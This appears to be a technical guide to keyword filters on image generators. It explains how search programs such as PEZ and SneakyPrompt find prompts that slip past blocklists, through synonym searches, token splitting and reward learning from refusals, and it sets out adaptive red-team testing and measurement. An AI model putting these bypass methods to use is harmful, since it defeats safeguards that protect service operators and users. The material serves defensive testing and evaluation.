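Since hard exclusion is simpler and can't return a banned word, it may seem odd that anyone uses a penalty. One reason is that many search programs change one word at a time. Take "a dog chasing a puppy", which contains two banned words. If the program replaces "dog" first, "a canine chasing a puppy" still contains one, and hard exclusion rejects it. The same happens if it replaces "puppy" first, so the program can't take a single step. Under a penalty of 0.20, the original scores 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the half-changed sentence has a similarity of 0.95, it scores 0.75, and if "a canine chasing a hound"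 has a similarity of 0.90, it scores 0.90. The score rises at each step and leads the program to a permitted prompt. (A program with hard exclusion can avoid the trap by starting from a permitted prompt.)

A penalty also suits a tester who has only guessed which words are on the list. If a guess is wrong, excluding the word outright removes a usable substitute, whereas with a small penalty the search can still choose that word when no other works nearly as well.

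### What one more entry costs the search

Suppose the operator notices "canine" in the log and bans it. The search now returns "hound", with a similarity of 0.85, which is 0.03 lower than that of "canine". If the image model draws a recognisable dog for any word above 0.80, it will still draw one despite the ban.

Blocking the substitute words that a search program finds mostly harms other users. "Canine" also appears in requests for pictures of canine teeth, and "hound" would match "a hound's-tooth jacket" in any filter that splits words at apostrophes and hyphens. The program can find another substitute in a moment, but each word added to the blocklist is a new source of wrongful blocks until someone reviews it.

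The operator also can't expect to ban so many words that the search finds nothing. With 10,000 permitted words, there are a trillion possible three-word phrases. If only one in a billion of them makes the model draw a dog, a thousand phrases still work.

The operator should therefore judge "canine" like any other entry, by the prompts in ordinary traffic that it alone blocks. Banning "puppy" is worthwhile because many people type it without any thought of the filter. Banning a rare word only because a search program found it mostly helps if that exact prompt is circulating. The gap in similarity between the banned word and the nearest permitted one is more useful to the operator. If the gap is small, the list won't stop a search, and another check has to recognise the dog.

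In the toy case, a tester could also credit the longer blocklist for a failure caused by too small a λ. With λ at 0.13, the search returned "canine" before the operator banned it. After the ban, the scores including the penalty are 0.87 for "dog", 0.79 for "puppy", 0.75 for "canine" and 0.85 for "hound", so the search goes back to "dog" and the filter blocks it. With λ at 0.16, the search would have found "hound", which is not banned. Before reporting that a penalised search failed, a tester should raise λ or repeat the run with hard exclusion.

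### Excluding a token doesn't exclude the word

Search programs usually build prompts from tokens, because the text encoder takes tokens as input. Removing the token "dog" from the vocabulary, the obvious way to apply hard exclusion, can fail because the program can still put "do" next to "g" and produce the text "dog".

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to cut a word of n letters into pieces, because each of the n − 1 gaps between letters either has a cut or doesn't. "Dog" has four: "dog", "do" and "g", "d" and "og", and the three single letters. "Dachshund" has 256. The vocabulary won't contain every piece, but it normally contains the single letters, so the search can still spell the word at least one way. Removing all the pieces isn't practical, because a search without "do" or "g" would lose many other English words.

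Excluding tokens can also make it hard to produce words that a whole-word filter would allow. If the vocabulary has no single token for "dogsled", the program needs "dog" and "sled" to write it, so it can't easily produce the word when "dog" is excluded.

The search therefore has to join its tokens into text and run that text through the filter, including its normalisation, match rule and exceptions. It should then split the text into tokens again and recalculate the similarity. The service's tokenizer will probably turn "dog" back into a single token, so the pair "do" and "g" that the search scored may never reach the model.

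Using the real filter also changes what the search finds. A whole-word rule that bans "dog" still permits "dogs", which is likely to be more similar to "dog" than "canine" is. The search will return "dogs" first, then perhaps "doggy", and will turn to synonyms only after the operator switches to a stem or substring rule. An operator who sees such results should correct the match rule before adding words to the blocklist.

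### PEZ

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, describe a search called PEZ, which they built mainly to find short prompts that reproduce a given picture. PEZ uses gradients, which show how a small change in each number would affect the result, so a program can improve its answer in repeated small steps.

Tokens don't allow small steps. Inside the text encoder, each token has its own vector, and there is nothing between the vector for "canine" and the vector for "hound". PEZ gets around this by keeping a list of free vectors, P, that can take any values, and converting them into real tokens whenever it needs to measure them. Each step has three parts:

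1. Replace each free vector with the vector of the nearest real token: P′ = Proj(P).
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at those real tokens: g = ∇L(P′).
3. Move the free vectors, and not the real tokens, against the gradient: P ← P − γg, where γ sets the size of the step.

After the last step, the program replaces the free vectors with their nearest tokens once more and prints the result as text.

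Keeping the free vectors lets small steps add up. Suppose there are only two tokens, at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves the vector 0.2 toward 1. A program that rounds to the nearest token after every step goes from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0 forever. PEZ keeps the 0.2 and moves to 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

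To match a text, the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

L = 1 − cos(f(t), f(P′))

Here f is the text encoder. In the toy case, "dog" has a loss of 0, "canine" 0.12 and "hound" 0.15. To match a picture, the program replaces f(t) with the picture's embedding. This works because its CLIP models place texts and pictures in the same space.

These equations contain no term for banned words, and Wen and colleagues don't explain how they excluded any. A count of banned words wouldn't work well as a term in the loss, because it changes only in jumps of one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It would be much easier to delete the banned tokens from the table of vectors, so that step 1 can never select them. In another experiment, the researchers similarly allowed only tokens from a bank of keywords common in prompts. This slightly improved the match between original and regenerated pictures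 on all four of their image collections, for example from 0.674 to 0.689 on a set of everyday photographs. So restricting the vocabulary doesn't have to hurt the search, although a blocklist removes the most useful words, which the keyword bank kept.

The researchers use "Afghan" as their example of a banned word. Midjourney had blocked every prompt containing those letters because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. The rule would also have blocked requests for Afghan hounds. PEZ searched for a prompt that matched the features of "Afghan girl" without the banned word, and Midjourney returned a picture that the researchers judged to be a reproduction of the photograph. They noticed that the prompt seemed to link the woman in it to the Taliban, which was wrong. The search had followed associations in the encoder, which can produce the right picture even when they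 are false.

Wen and colleagues also show the search continuing as more words are banned, and they claim that an attacker can "consistently" get around such additions. They give no success rate, no number of failed attempts and no results for other banned words, so the example shows only that a search could get past this list at least once, in 2023, on a service that has since stopped relying on banned words.

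A search may need very little contact with the service. PEZ does all its measuring on the tester's own computer, with an open encoder, so the service receives only the finished prompt.

### SneakyPrompt

The next program, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), learns from the service's replies. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't have the blocklist or know what kind of filter the service uses. The attacker submits a prompt and gets either a picture or a refusal.

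The program picks out the words that probably caused the refusal and replaces each with three tokens. In the standard setting it draws these from about 29,000 short tokens, so a single banned word has about 25 trillion possible replacements. The program can make only 60 attempts, so it has to learn from each one. It does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the probabilities of its choices according to a numerical reward. The reward for attempt q out of a maximum of Q is:

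- after a pass, the similarity between the picture and the target text
- after a block, −q / (10Q)

With Q = 60, a block on attempt 6 gives −6/600 = −0.01, and a block on attempt 60 gives −60/600 = −0.1. The penalty grows with each attempt because the researchers wanted to discourage searches that use many attempts.

The program then changes its probabilities to reduce this loss:

loss = −r × ln P(C)

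P(C) is the probability that the program gave to the replacement C it just tried, and r is the reward. The program lowers the loss by making C more likely if r is positive and less likely if r is negative. The size of r determines how much the probabilities change. A pass with a similarity of 0.2 therefore moves them 20 times as strongly as a block on attempt 6, but only twice as strongly as a block on attempt 60.

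The search ends successfully when the similarity reaches 0.26. CLIP usually gives lower similarities between a picture and a text than between two related texts, so this threshold can't be compared directly with the invented values above. Even pictures that the model made from the original requests, with the filter off, averaged only 0.298.

Unlike the penalty λ × b(p), this reward doesn't depend on the number of banned words, which the program can't count without the list. Every refusal at a given attempt gets the same penalty, whether the prompt contained one banned word or five. A blocked prompt also returns no picture, so there is no similarity to subtract a penalty from. But the reward works for any kind of filter, including checks on the finished picture.

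The published version is a better source for the method than the May 2023 preprint by Yang and colleagues. The preprint's equation states the reward correctly, but its step-by-step algorithm reverses it, giving the similarity reward when a prompt is blocked.

### Nonsense words and real ones

To avoid printing offensive material, Yang and colleagues also tested the method on sentences about dogs and cats. An example in the preprint replaces a sentence about a dog with "The playful shksje ran around the park, chasing after a frisbee". In the published version, "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little glucose" led DALL·E 2 to draw a cat.

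The rest of the sentence is a simpler explanation for the dog than "shksje" meaning "dog" to the model, because something playful that chases a frisbee around a park is nearly always a dog. The search found "shksje" on its first attempt, before it had received any reward to learn from. A tester would have to submit the same sentence with the animal left out to find out what the nonsense word contributes, and the paper's comparisons don't include that test.

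The published algorithm also needs a sentence around the banned word. It stops once it has replaced at least 30% of the tokens, so it would get only one attempt at "a sleeping dog", because one word is a third of the phrase.

The preprint suggested four defences, including two checks on the prompt. One would block any word that isn't in a dictionary, though Yang and colleagues warned that a later search might get around this by using only real words. In the published version, they got around it themselves by limiting the search to 10,000 common English words. Against a plain word list, the average number of attempts rose from 2.26 to 4.51, but every search still got past the list. A dictionary check also blocks unusual names and prompts in other languages, which is a serious drawback for a defence that adds only about two attempts.

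The other check would compare each token's embedding, instead of the whole sentence's, with the forbidden concepts. The researchers expected this to "essentially block" their method, but they don't report testing it. It would probably catch "canine" and "hound", but it seems much less likely to catch "glucose", which on its own has nothing to do with cats.

### Results by type of filter

Yang and colleagues ran their program against six filters on Stable Diffusion and against the built-in safeguards of DALL·E 2. The dog and cat row below uses 100 sentences that ChatGPT wrote about those animals. The other rows use 200 requests for forbidden pictures, also written by ChatGPT.

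| Filter | Original requests it stopped | Searches that ended in a pass | Average attempts | Passes when someone reused a successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own check, which compares the picture with 17 listed concepts | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
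| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Dog and cat image classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| DALL·E 2's safeguards | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

The word list blocked every original request, as DALL·E 2's safeguards did, but it resisted the search less well than any other filter in the table. The program averaged only 2.26 attempts, so it can hardly have learned anything. Nearly any replacement gets past a word list, so the program presumably used its second and third attempts to look for a better picture.

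The last column shows another weakness of text filters. Once somebody finds a prompt that gets past a word list, anyone can reuse it until the operator changes the list. A check on the picture may still catch a later attempt with the same prompt, because an image generator starts from random noise and produces a different picture each time.

The random noise also complicates the results for image checks. The dog and cat classifier missed 19% of the original requests. If every new picture had an independent 19% chance of getting through, resubmitting the same sentence would take about five attempts on average to succeed, fewer than the 17.25 that the search took. The chances probably aren't independent, since some sentences will produce an obvious dog every time. Still, a tester should try resubmitting the same sentence before attributing a pass to the search program.

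The published definition counts any prompt that gets through the filter, even if it doesn't produce a forbidden picture, so the column of passes doesn't measure bypasses in the sense used here. The preprint's definition requires a forbidden picture but divides by the total number of attempts, so a search that averages 9.51 attempts couldn't score 100%. Both versions report the same percentages, so the published definition must be the one that fits them.

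Yang and colleagues checked the pictures separately with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. Pictures that Stable Diffusion made without a filter had a distance of 113 from real images of the forbidden kinds, while pictures of dogs and cats had a distance of 299. Pictures from prompts that passed the word list had a distance of 129, so most of them probably showed forbidden content. The distance was 184 for prompts that passed the text classifier and 187 for those that passed DALL·E 2, which suggests that more of those pictures did not show forbidden content. FID compares whole collections, however, so it can't show what share of the pictures broke the rule.

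The table only weakly supports the researchers' further conclusion that filters with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained model) resist the search better. The image classifier that uses CLIP embeddings has about 216,000 parameters but took more attempts to get past than the plain image classifier, which has about 2.3 million. The seven filters also differ in what they check and in their training data, so there are too few to isolate the effect of size.

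Only the DALL·E 2 result comes from a commercial service, a limitation that the paper's reviewers raised. Yang and colleagues replied that other services were too expensive or had no well-documented API. It is also unclear how much DALL·E 2's blocklist contributed to the result, since Villa and colleagues found signs of a second check behind it.

### What the search needs, and where it fails

Every search of this kind needs a way to measure meaning, which in practice is a text encoder similar, but not necessarily identical, to the one in the target system. Yang and colleagues' program needed 9.60 attempts on average with the exact encoder that Stable Diffusion uses and 9.51 with a different one. With the exact encoder, the pictures matched the target somewhat better, with an FID of 97 instead of 108. An operator therefore gains little by hiding its encoder if a public one behaves much like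 it.

Learning from feedback reduces the number of attempts the program needs. Against Stable Diffusion's built-in check, a version that picked replacements at random needed 1,094 attempts on average, over a hundred times as many as the version that learned from rewards. Learning accounts for only part of this difference, because the learning version's rules for stopping early also contributed.

An attacker can replace some of the feedback with computation on their own machine. In one variant, the program compared the text embeddings of the candidate and the target locally and submitted a prompt only when they were close enough. This cut the average number of attempts from 9.51 to 2.18. But the share of searches that got a prompt through fell from 100% to 96.42%, and the pictures matched the target less well, with a FID of 149 instead of 108. A limit on attempts hinders a program that learns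 from refusals much more than one that does most of its work beforehand.

A search can fail even when it has everything it needs, because its score is only a proxy for the quality of the picture. Wen and colleagues found that longer prompts always reduced PEZ's loss but didn't always improve the pictures. Prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best results. Beyond that length, the program found text that scored well with the encoder but guided the image model less well.

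The measurement can also be wrong if the service changes the prompt. A language model that rewrites requests might well turn "the adorable little glucose" into a description of a sugar cube. PEZ could not detect this because it doesn't use the service's pictures. SneakyPrompt would get a low reward for the sugar cube and use another attempt to try a different prompt.

*AutoPrompt* (Liu, 2025) criticises earlier searches because they usually need access to the model's internal workings, work slowly on one prompt at a time, and produce meaningless prompts that filters easily block. This criticism fits PEZ better than SneakyPrompt, which needs no internal access and can keep to English words. But a sentence about petting glucose would still look strange to a person reading the log or to a classifier that scores how natural text is.

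Newer programs use language models to write the prompts. Liu reports producing readable prompts nearly a thousand times faster than the methods he used for comparison. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that, once trained, writes such prompts without repeated attempts on the target service. *GenBreak*, a paper from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, includes a penalty for banned words in the reward used to train a language model to write attack prompts. When the model is trained in advance, most of the search is over before the service receives any prompts, and the operator's log may contain only one fluent sentence with no word from the blocklist.

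## Testing a filter against an adversary who adapts

A filter can stop every prompt in a prepared test and still fail against a person or program that changes each prompt after a refusal. To find out how long the filter would withstand such an attacker, the operator needs a tester who also changes each refused prompt.

### A protocol for testing your own system

The tester starts with a written rule, such as "no pictures of dogs", that bans a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content. *MacPrompt* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, used dogs, cats, cars and birds as stand-ins. This lets testers save and share their prompts and pictures without handling harmful material. The model should draw the stand-in well, and the stand-in should have about as many synonyms as the real content, because a subject with few synonyms makes a blocklist look stronger than it is.

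The operator writes a blocklist for dogs by the same procedure as the real list and loads it into a private copy of the service. The results then apply to the list and its match rules, but not to an image classifier trained on real forbidden pictures, which would ignore a dog. A test of the whole system therefore also needs a program that recognises dogs.

Next, the tester records what they know about the filter. An outsider sees only a picture or a refusal and how long it took to arrive. An insider may also have the list, the match rule and the scores of any classifier. Both situations are worth testing, since the insider's result shows what would happen if the list leaked, as Copilot's did.

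The query budget, the number of attempts the tester may make on each request, should match what a determined user could manage. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model by training another on its answers, points out that attackers can get more attempts by evading rate limits, paying for a higher tier or using several accounts. Three accounts with 50 prompts a day each give 4,500 attempts in a month. The tester should also record any computation done beforehand, since it can replace many attempts, as it did for SneakyPrompt.

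The tester starts with the easiest tests, submitting the plain request several times and then the fixed disguises (respellings, look-alike letters, split words, encodings and translations), before running an adaptive search. People should also try to get past the filter if the operator can afford it. Someone then checks every returned picture against the rule, because a prompt that gets through counts as a bypass only if the picture breaks the rule. The tester also submits ordinary prompts to count wrongful blocks, since a filter that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

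The operator repeats the tests after each change to the list. If the search finds "hound" and the operator bans it, the next test on dogs will look better, but the operator has only learned about dogs. To find out whether the procedure has improved, the operator holds back a few concepts, such as horses and rabbits, writes lists for them with the revised procedure, and tests those lists. A general fix, such as joining runs of single letters, should also help with horses, but banning "hound" won't. Once the operator changes anything because of the results for horses, horses are no longer a fair test and the operator needs a new concept.

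### What to count

Researchers usually report an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of goals that an attacker reached. That can differ hugely from the share of attacks that worked.

In an invented test, a program has 40 requests for dog pictures, called targets, and can make up to 50 attempts on each. It stops working on a target after the first bypass. It succeeds on 24 targets, using 480 attempts in total, and fails on the other 16 after using all 800 attempts allowed for them. The tester then submits each of the 24 successful prompts ten more times.

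| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses per attempt | 24 of 1,280 attempts | 1.9% |
| Targets bypassed within 10 attempts | 8 of 40 targets | 20% |
| Targets bypassed within 50 attempts | 24 of 40 targets | 60% |
| Median attempts needed, successes only | 24 targets | 16 |
| Median attempts needed, all targets | 40 targets, with failures counted as over 50 | 35 |
| Reuses that worked | 168 of 240 resubmissions | 70% |
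| Prompts that worked on every reuse | 12 of 24 prompts | 50% |

All seven figures are correct. Someone selling the filter would quote 1.9%, and someone selling the search program would quote 60%.

A single bypass rate for a fixed budget of attempts counts a bypass on the first attempt the same as one on the fiftieth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more attempts. Reporting the share of targets bypassed at several budgets is more informative, because readers can pick the budget that fits their service.

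*The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between a prompt that works at least once in several attempts and one that works every time. The second kind is more worrying if people share prompts, because others can reuse it reliably. The measured success rate also depends on how many pictures the model generates per prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports separate rates for one picture and for four, and counts a four-picture attack as successful if any of the pictures is unsafe.

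Chouldechova and colleagues found earlier research in which one attack on a chatbot had a success rate of 89% and a competing attack had 31%, but the first got 392 answers to each request and the second got one. If each answer has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored those answers. A tester should therefore give the plain request as many attempts as the attack gets.

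### Small chances add up

If each attempt has the same chance p of producing a bypass, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one bypass in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A filter that stops 98% of attempts will probably fail against anyone willing to try 50 times, because the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The formula applies to one target at a time. If half the targets have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half can't be bypassed at all, the average is still 2%, but the program will get past only about 44% of targets in 50 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that, in general, the average success rate across unequal targets rises more slowly than the formula suggests. An adaptive search's chance per attempt should improve as it learns, which would make its success rate rise faster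 than the formula suggests.

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to bypass a filter and all of them fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true bypass rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Even if only 1% of attempts get past the filter, a user who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test attempts, all of them blocked.

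The bound also applies only to the search that produced it and to targets like the ones in the test. A better search might succeed on its third attempt. Attempts within one adaptive run also aren't independent, since each depends on the results of the ones before. If the 300 attempts came from six runs of 50, it is safer to count them as six trials. Six failures show only that the chance of success per run is probably below 39%.

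### What happened when researchers adapted their attacks

The best recent evidence that adaptive tests overturn the results of fixed ones comes from research on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Others target prompt injections, instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. The defences used added instructions, further training, hidden signals or separate classifiers, and none was a plain word list.

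The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, from automated searches to a contest for human testers. The attacks' success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI assistants that can send emails and use other tools. The fixed test applied one standard attack text, while the search could make up to 800 queries per task. These are the results for some of the defences on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

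| Defence | Success in the fixed test | Success of the search | Median queries when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (special marks around part of the text) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

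PIGuard and MELON looked perfect in the fixed test. PIGuard helped somewhat against the search, which succeeded less often and needed more queries than with no defence. But the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Spotlighting made almost no difference.

The researchers gave the search program the classifiers' confidence scores, which most users wouldn't have. The human contestants had less information but did better. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the program attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because hundreds of people could attempt each combination and the program ran once. The best person who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

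The contest also shows that attackers can beat a defense even when few of their submissions succeed. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, down from 11.1% without it, but people still beat the challenge. For GPT-5 with another detector, the paper gives a success rate of 0.0% per submission, although it also reports that contestants defeated every challenge. A few successes may have rounded to zero, or the two results may be based on different definitions of success, since the main text includes some attacks that the contest's scoring didn't count.

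These percentages don't carry over to image generators, but the pattern does match SneakyPrompt's result for a word list.

### Errors that flatter the filter

A fixed test set overstates a filter's performance most when the operator has already used the set to improve the list. Once the operator has added every disguise in the set to the list, the next test finds no misses, but it doesn't show how the filter handles other disguises.

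A weak search also makes a system look safer than it is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a program that rewords requests to a small open chatbot. It succeeded on 64% of requests when it ran five separate searches per request, but only 16% when it ran one.

Testers can also go wrong by treating gibberish as safe. A prompt full of nonsense words can still produce a picture of a dog, so the tester has to look at the image. A chatbot's encoded answer may look like gibberish until someone decodes it.

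Automatic judges, programs that decide whether an output broke the rule, can miss violations too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 chatbot answers. A classifier built for the job found 97% of the harmful answers, but three general language models found only 6%, 17% and 65%. Putting a polite refusal in front of a harmful answer changed many of the language models' verdicts. The language models were small and their instructions were untuned, so better ones would probably do better, but a tester would need to check.

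### Errors that flatter the attack

The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful when the forbidden meaning has been lost. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a program translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases scored the attack at 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one chatbot, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

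In tests of a picture filter, counting every returned image as a bypass inflates the bypass rate. Using mild prompts also inflates it. *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025) suggests that one high pass rate in its comparison of text filters came from less overtly malicious prompts.

A lenient judge can do even more damage. Let α be the true share of outputs that break the rule, t the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester should expect to see:

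reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose the true rate of harmful pictures (α) is 2%, and 90% of harmful pictures (t) and 5% of harmless ones (f) are flagged. The reported rate is then 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, and most of the flagged pictures are harmless. A tester who knows t and f can calculate the true rate as (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

Repeated attempts make the judge's errors matter much more. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless pictures 92% of the time. The tester would report that the attack had succeeded on nearly every target, even if the model never drew a dog.

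This seems to happen in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for chatbot answers and found that automatic judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and keeps the worst had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers. People labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged, so the near-chance result comes from answers that are harder to judge than a normal mixture, which would include many obvious refusals.

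To account for the judge's errors, testers can have people label a random sample of the test's outputs, including some that the judge passed as harmless, and report the errors beside the result. A search program that receives the judge's scores needs extra checking. Nasr and colleagues saw one learn to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a tendency of the model and gave no information about the defence.

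### Slowing a search in a working service

A rate limit restricts how many prompts an account can submit in a given time. It helps only if the filter forces an attacker to make many attempts. SneakyPrompt got past a word list in too few attempts for any usable limit to stop it. It needed about 24 attempts to get past DALL·E 2's safeguards, so a limit of ten prompts a day would have made the attack take days instead of minutes. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same with chatbots, where capping attempts helped the stronger models but did little for the weaker ones.

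An operator can also warn or suspend accounts that collect many refusals. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful test prompts often got their accounts suspended, which made large-scale testing impractical. This suggests that suspensions slow people down, but it also shows that they hinder outside researchers. Attacks that require very many queries are easier to notice. For example, the automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) took about 660,000 queries to develop and set off many flags.

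A service can also look for many near-identical prompts from one account by storing an embedding of each prompt and comparing new prompts with the stored ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that such methods can flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera, and that an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. False alarms are a serious problem for image generators, because people normally refine a picture by submitting slightly different prompts. Repeated refusals of similar prompts are better evidence that someone is searching for a way past the filter, but an artist who rewords a wrongly blocked request will produce them too.

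Measured results for monitoring are mixed, and they come from language models:

- *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a whole conversation. It caught 12% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and raised false alarms on 15% of the others, so picking conversations at random would have worked better.
- *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a system that escalates every later prompt in a sequence after the first alarm. It blocked 67.5% of prompts that had previously succeeded, compared with 41.0% and 30.4% for two methods that check prompts individually. The experiment didn't measure how often ordinary users would trigger it.
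- *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports a monitor that flagged 1% of harmless inputs and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempts.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of how much any of these methods slows an attacker's search for prompts that get past a keyword filter on an image generator.

### Should a refusal name the word?

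If a refusal doesn't name the matched word, a user has to find it by testing parts of the prompt. If each test halves the possibilities, finding one banned word among 16 takes four extra attempts. An entry that matches only when two words are both present takes longer to find. Four more attempts are easy for a program but may be enough to make a casual user give up. No published experiment appears to compare refusals that name the word with refusals that don't on the same filter.

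An honest user benefits much more from an explanation. Someone who asks for a boxer in the ring and sees only "request refused" doesn't know what to change. If the message says that "boxer" caused the problem, they can type "prizefighter" instead. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people who received explanations had a less negative view of refusals afterwards, and the number of refusals made no significant difference overall. A participant in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of creative writers, asked for "a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people generally preferred a partial answer to other forms of refusal. These studies measure what people think of chatbot refusals, so they don't show whether an explanation helps anyone get past a filter.

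For most entries, naming the blocked word in the refusal seems worth the small loss of secrecy. For the most serious entries, the refusal can name only the relevant part of the rule. A service could also name the word in an account's first few refusals, then give less specific ones if many similar prompts follow. An operator worried about the lost secrecy can run the same search twice on held-back concepts, once with each message, and compare how many attempts each search takes.

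## Choosing the checks that go with a list

A keyword filter misses nearly any rewording, so most services need at least one other check. This table compares the usual candidates with a list:

| Check | How it works | Cost and delay | Changing the rule | Explaining a refusal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Compares characters with listed entries | Almost none | Minutes | Easy, by naming the entry | Misses synonyms, blocks innocent uses of a word |
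| Text classifier | A trained model scores the text | From almost nothing to a large share of the main model's computing | New training data, retraining and a new threshold | Can name a category but not the cause | Misses disguises unlike its training data |
| Concept check | Compares the prompt's embedding with those of listed concepts | About a millisecond | Minutes for a new concept | Can name the nearest concept | Confuses a concept with its harmless neighbours |
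| Language model that refuses or rewrites | Reads the prompt against written instructions | Tenths of a second to several seconds | Edit the instructions, then retest | Can write a reason, which may not be the real one | Gives different verdicts on the same prompt |
| Output check | A trained model inspects the finished picture | The whole cost of generation, plus its own | Usually retraining | Can say what it detected, though the user may not have asked for it | Confuses look-alikes, such as ketchup and blood |

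### Text classifiers

The best recent measurements of prompt classifiers come from chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to check the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer as it is written. The developers write a "constitution", a description of what is forbidden and what is allowed, and use it to generate artificial training examples. To change the rules, they edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This is quicker than collecting and labelling real prompts but much slower than adding a word to a list.

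The original system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on its successors, which guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to attack each design. A "serious break" in this table is a method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer:

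| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Production prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costly one second | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

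The second design helps because some answers can be understood only when read with the prompt. If a user defines "my old friend" as a dog, an answer about walking "my old friend" looks harmless on its own.

The third design is a cascade. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a better classifier that decides whether to refuse. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computing.

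In the fourth design, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the guarded model while it writes its answer. The model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which averages the two scores with nearly equal weights.

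A refusal rate of 0.05% is 1 prompt in 2,000. That includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful blocks is below the 0.07% at which half of a filter's blocks were right in the earlier base-rate example. But this classifier covers one narrow subject, and an image service that also bans nudity, violence and fake images of politicians shouldn't expect the same figure. The fall from 0.38% also overstates the progress, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% when its threshold was set in the same way as those of the newer designs.

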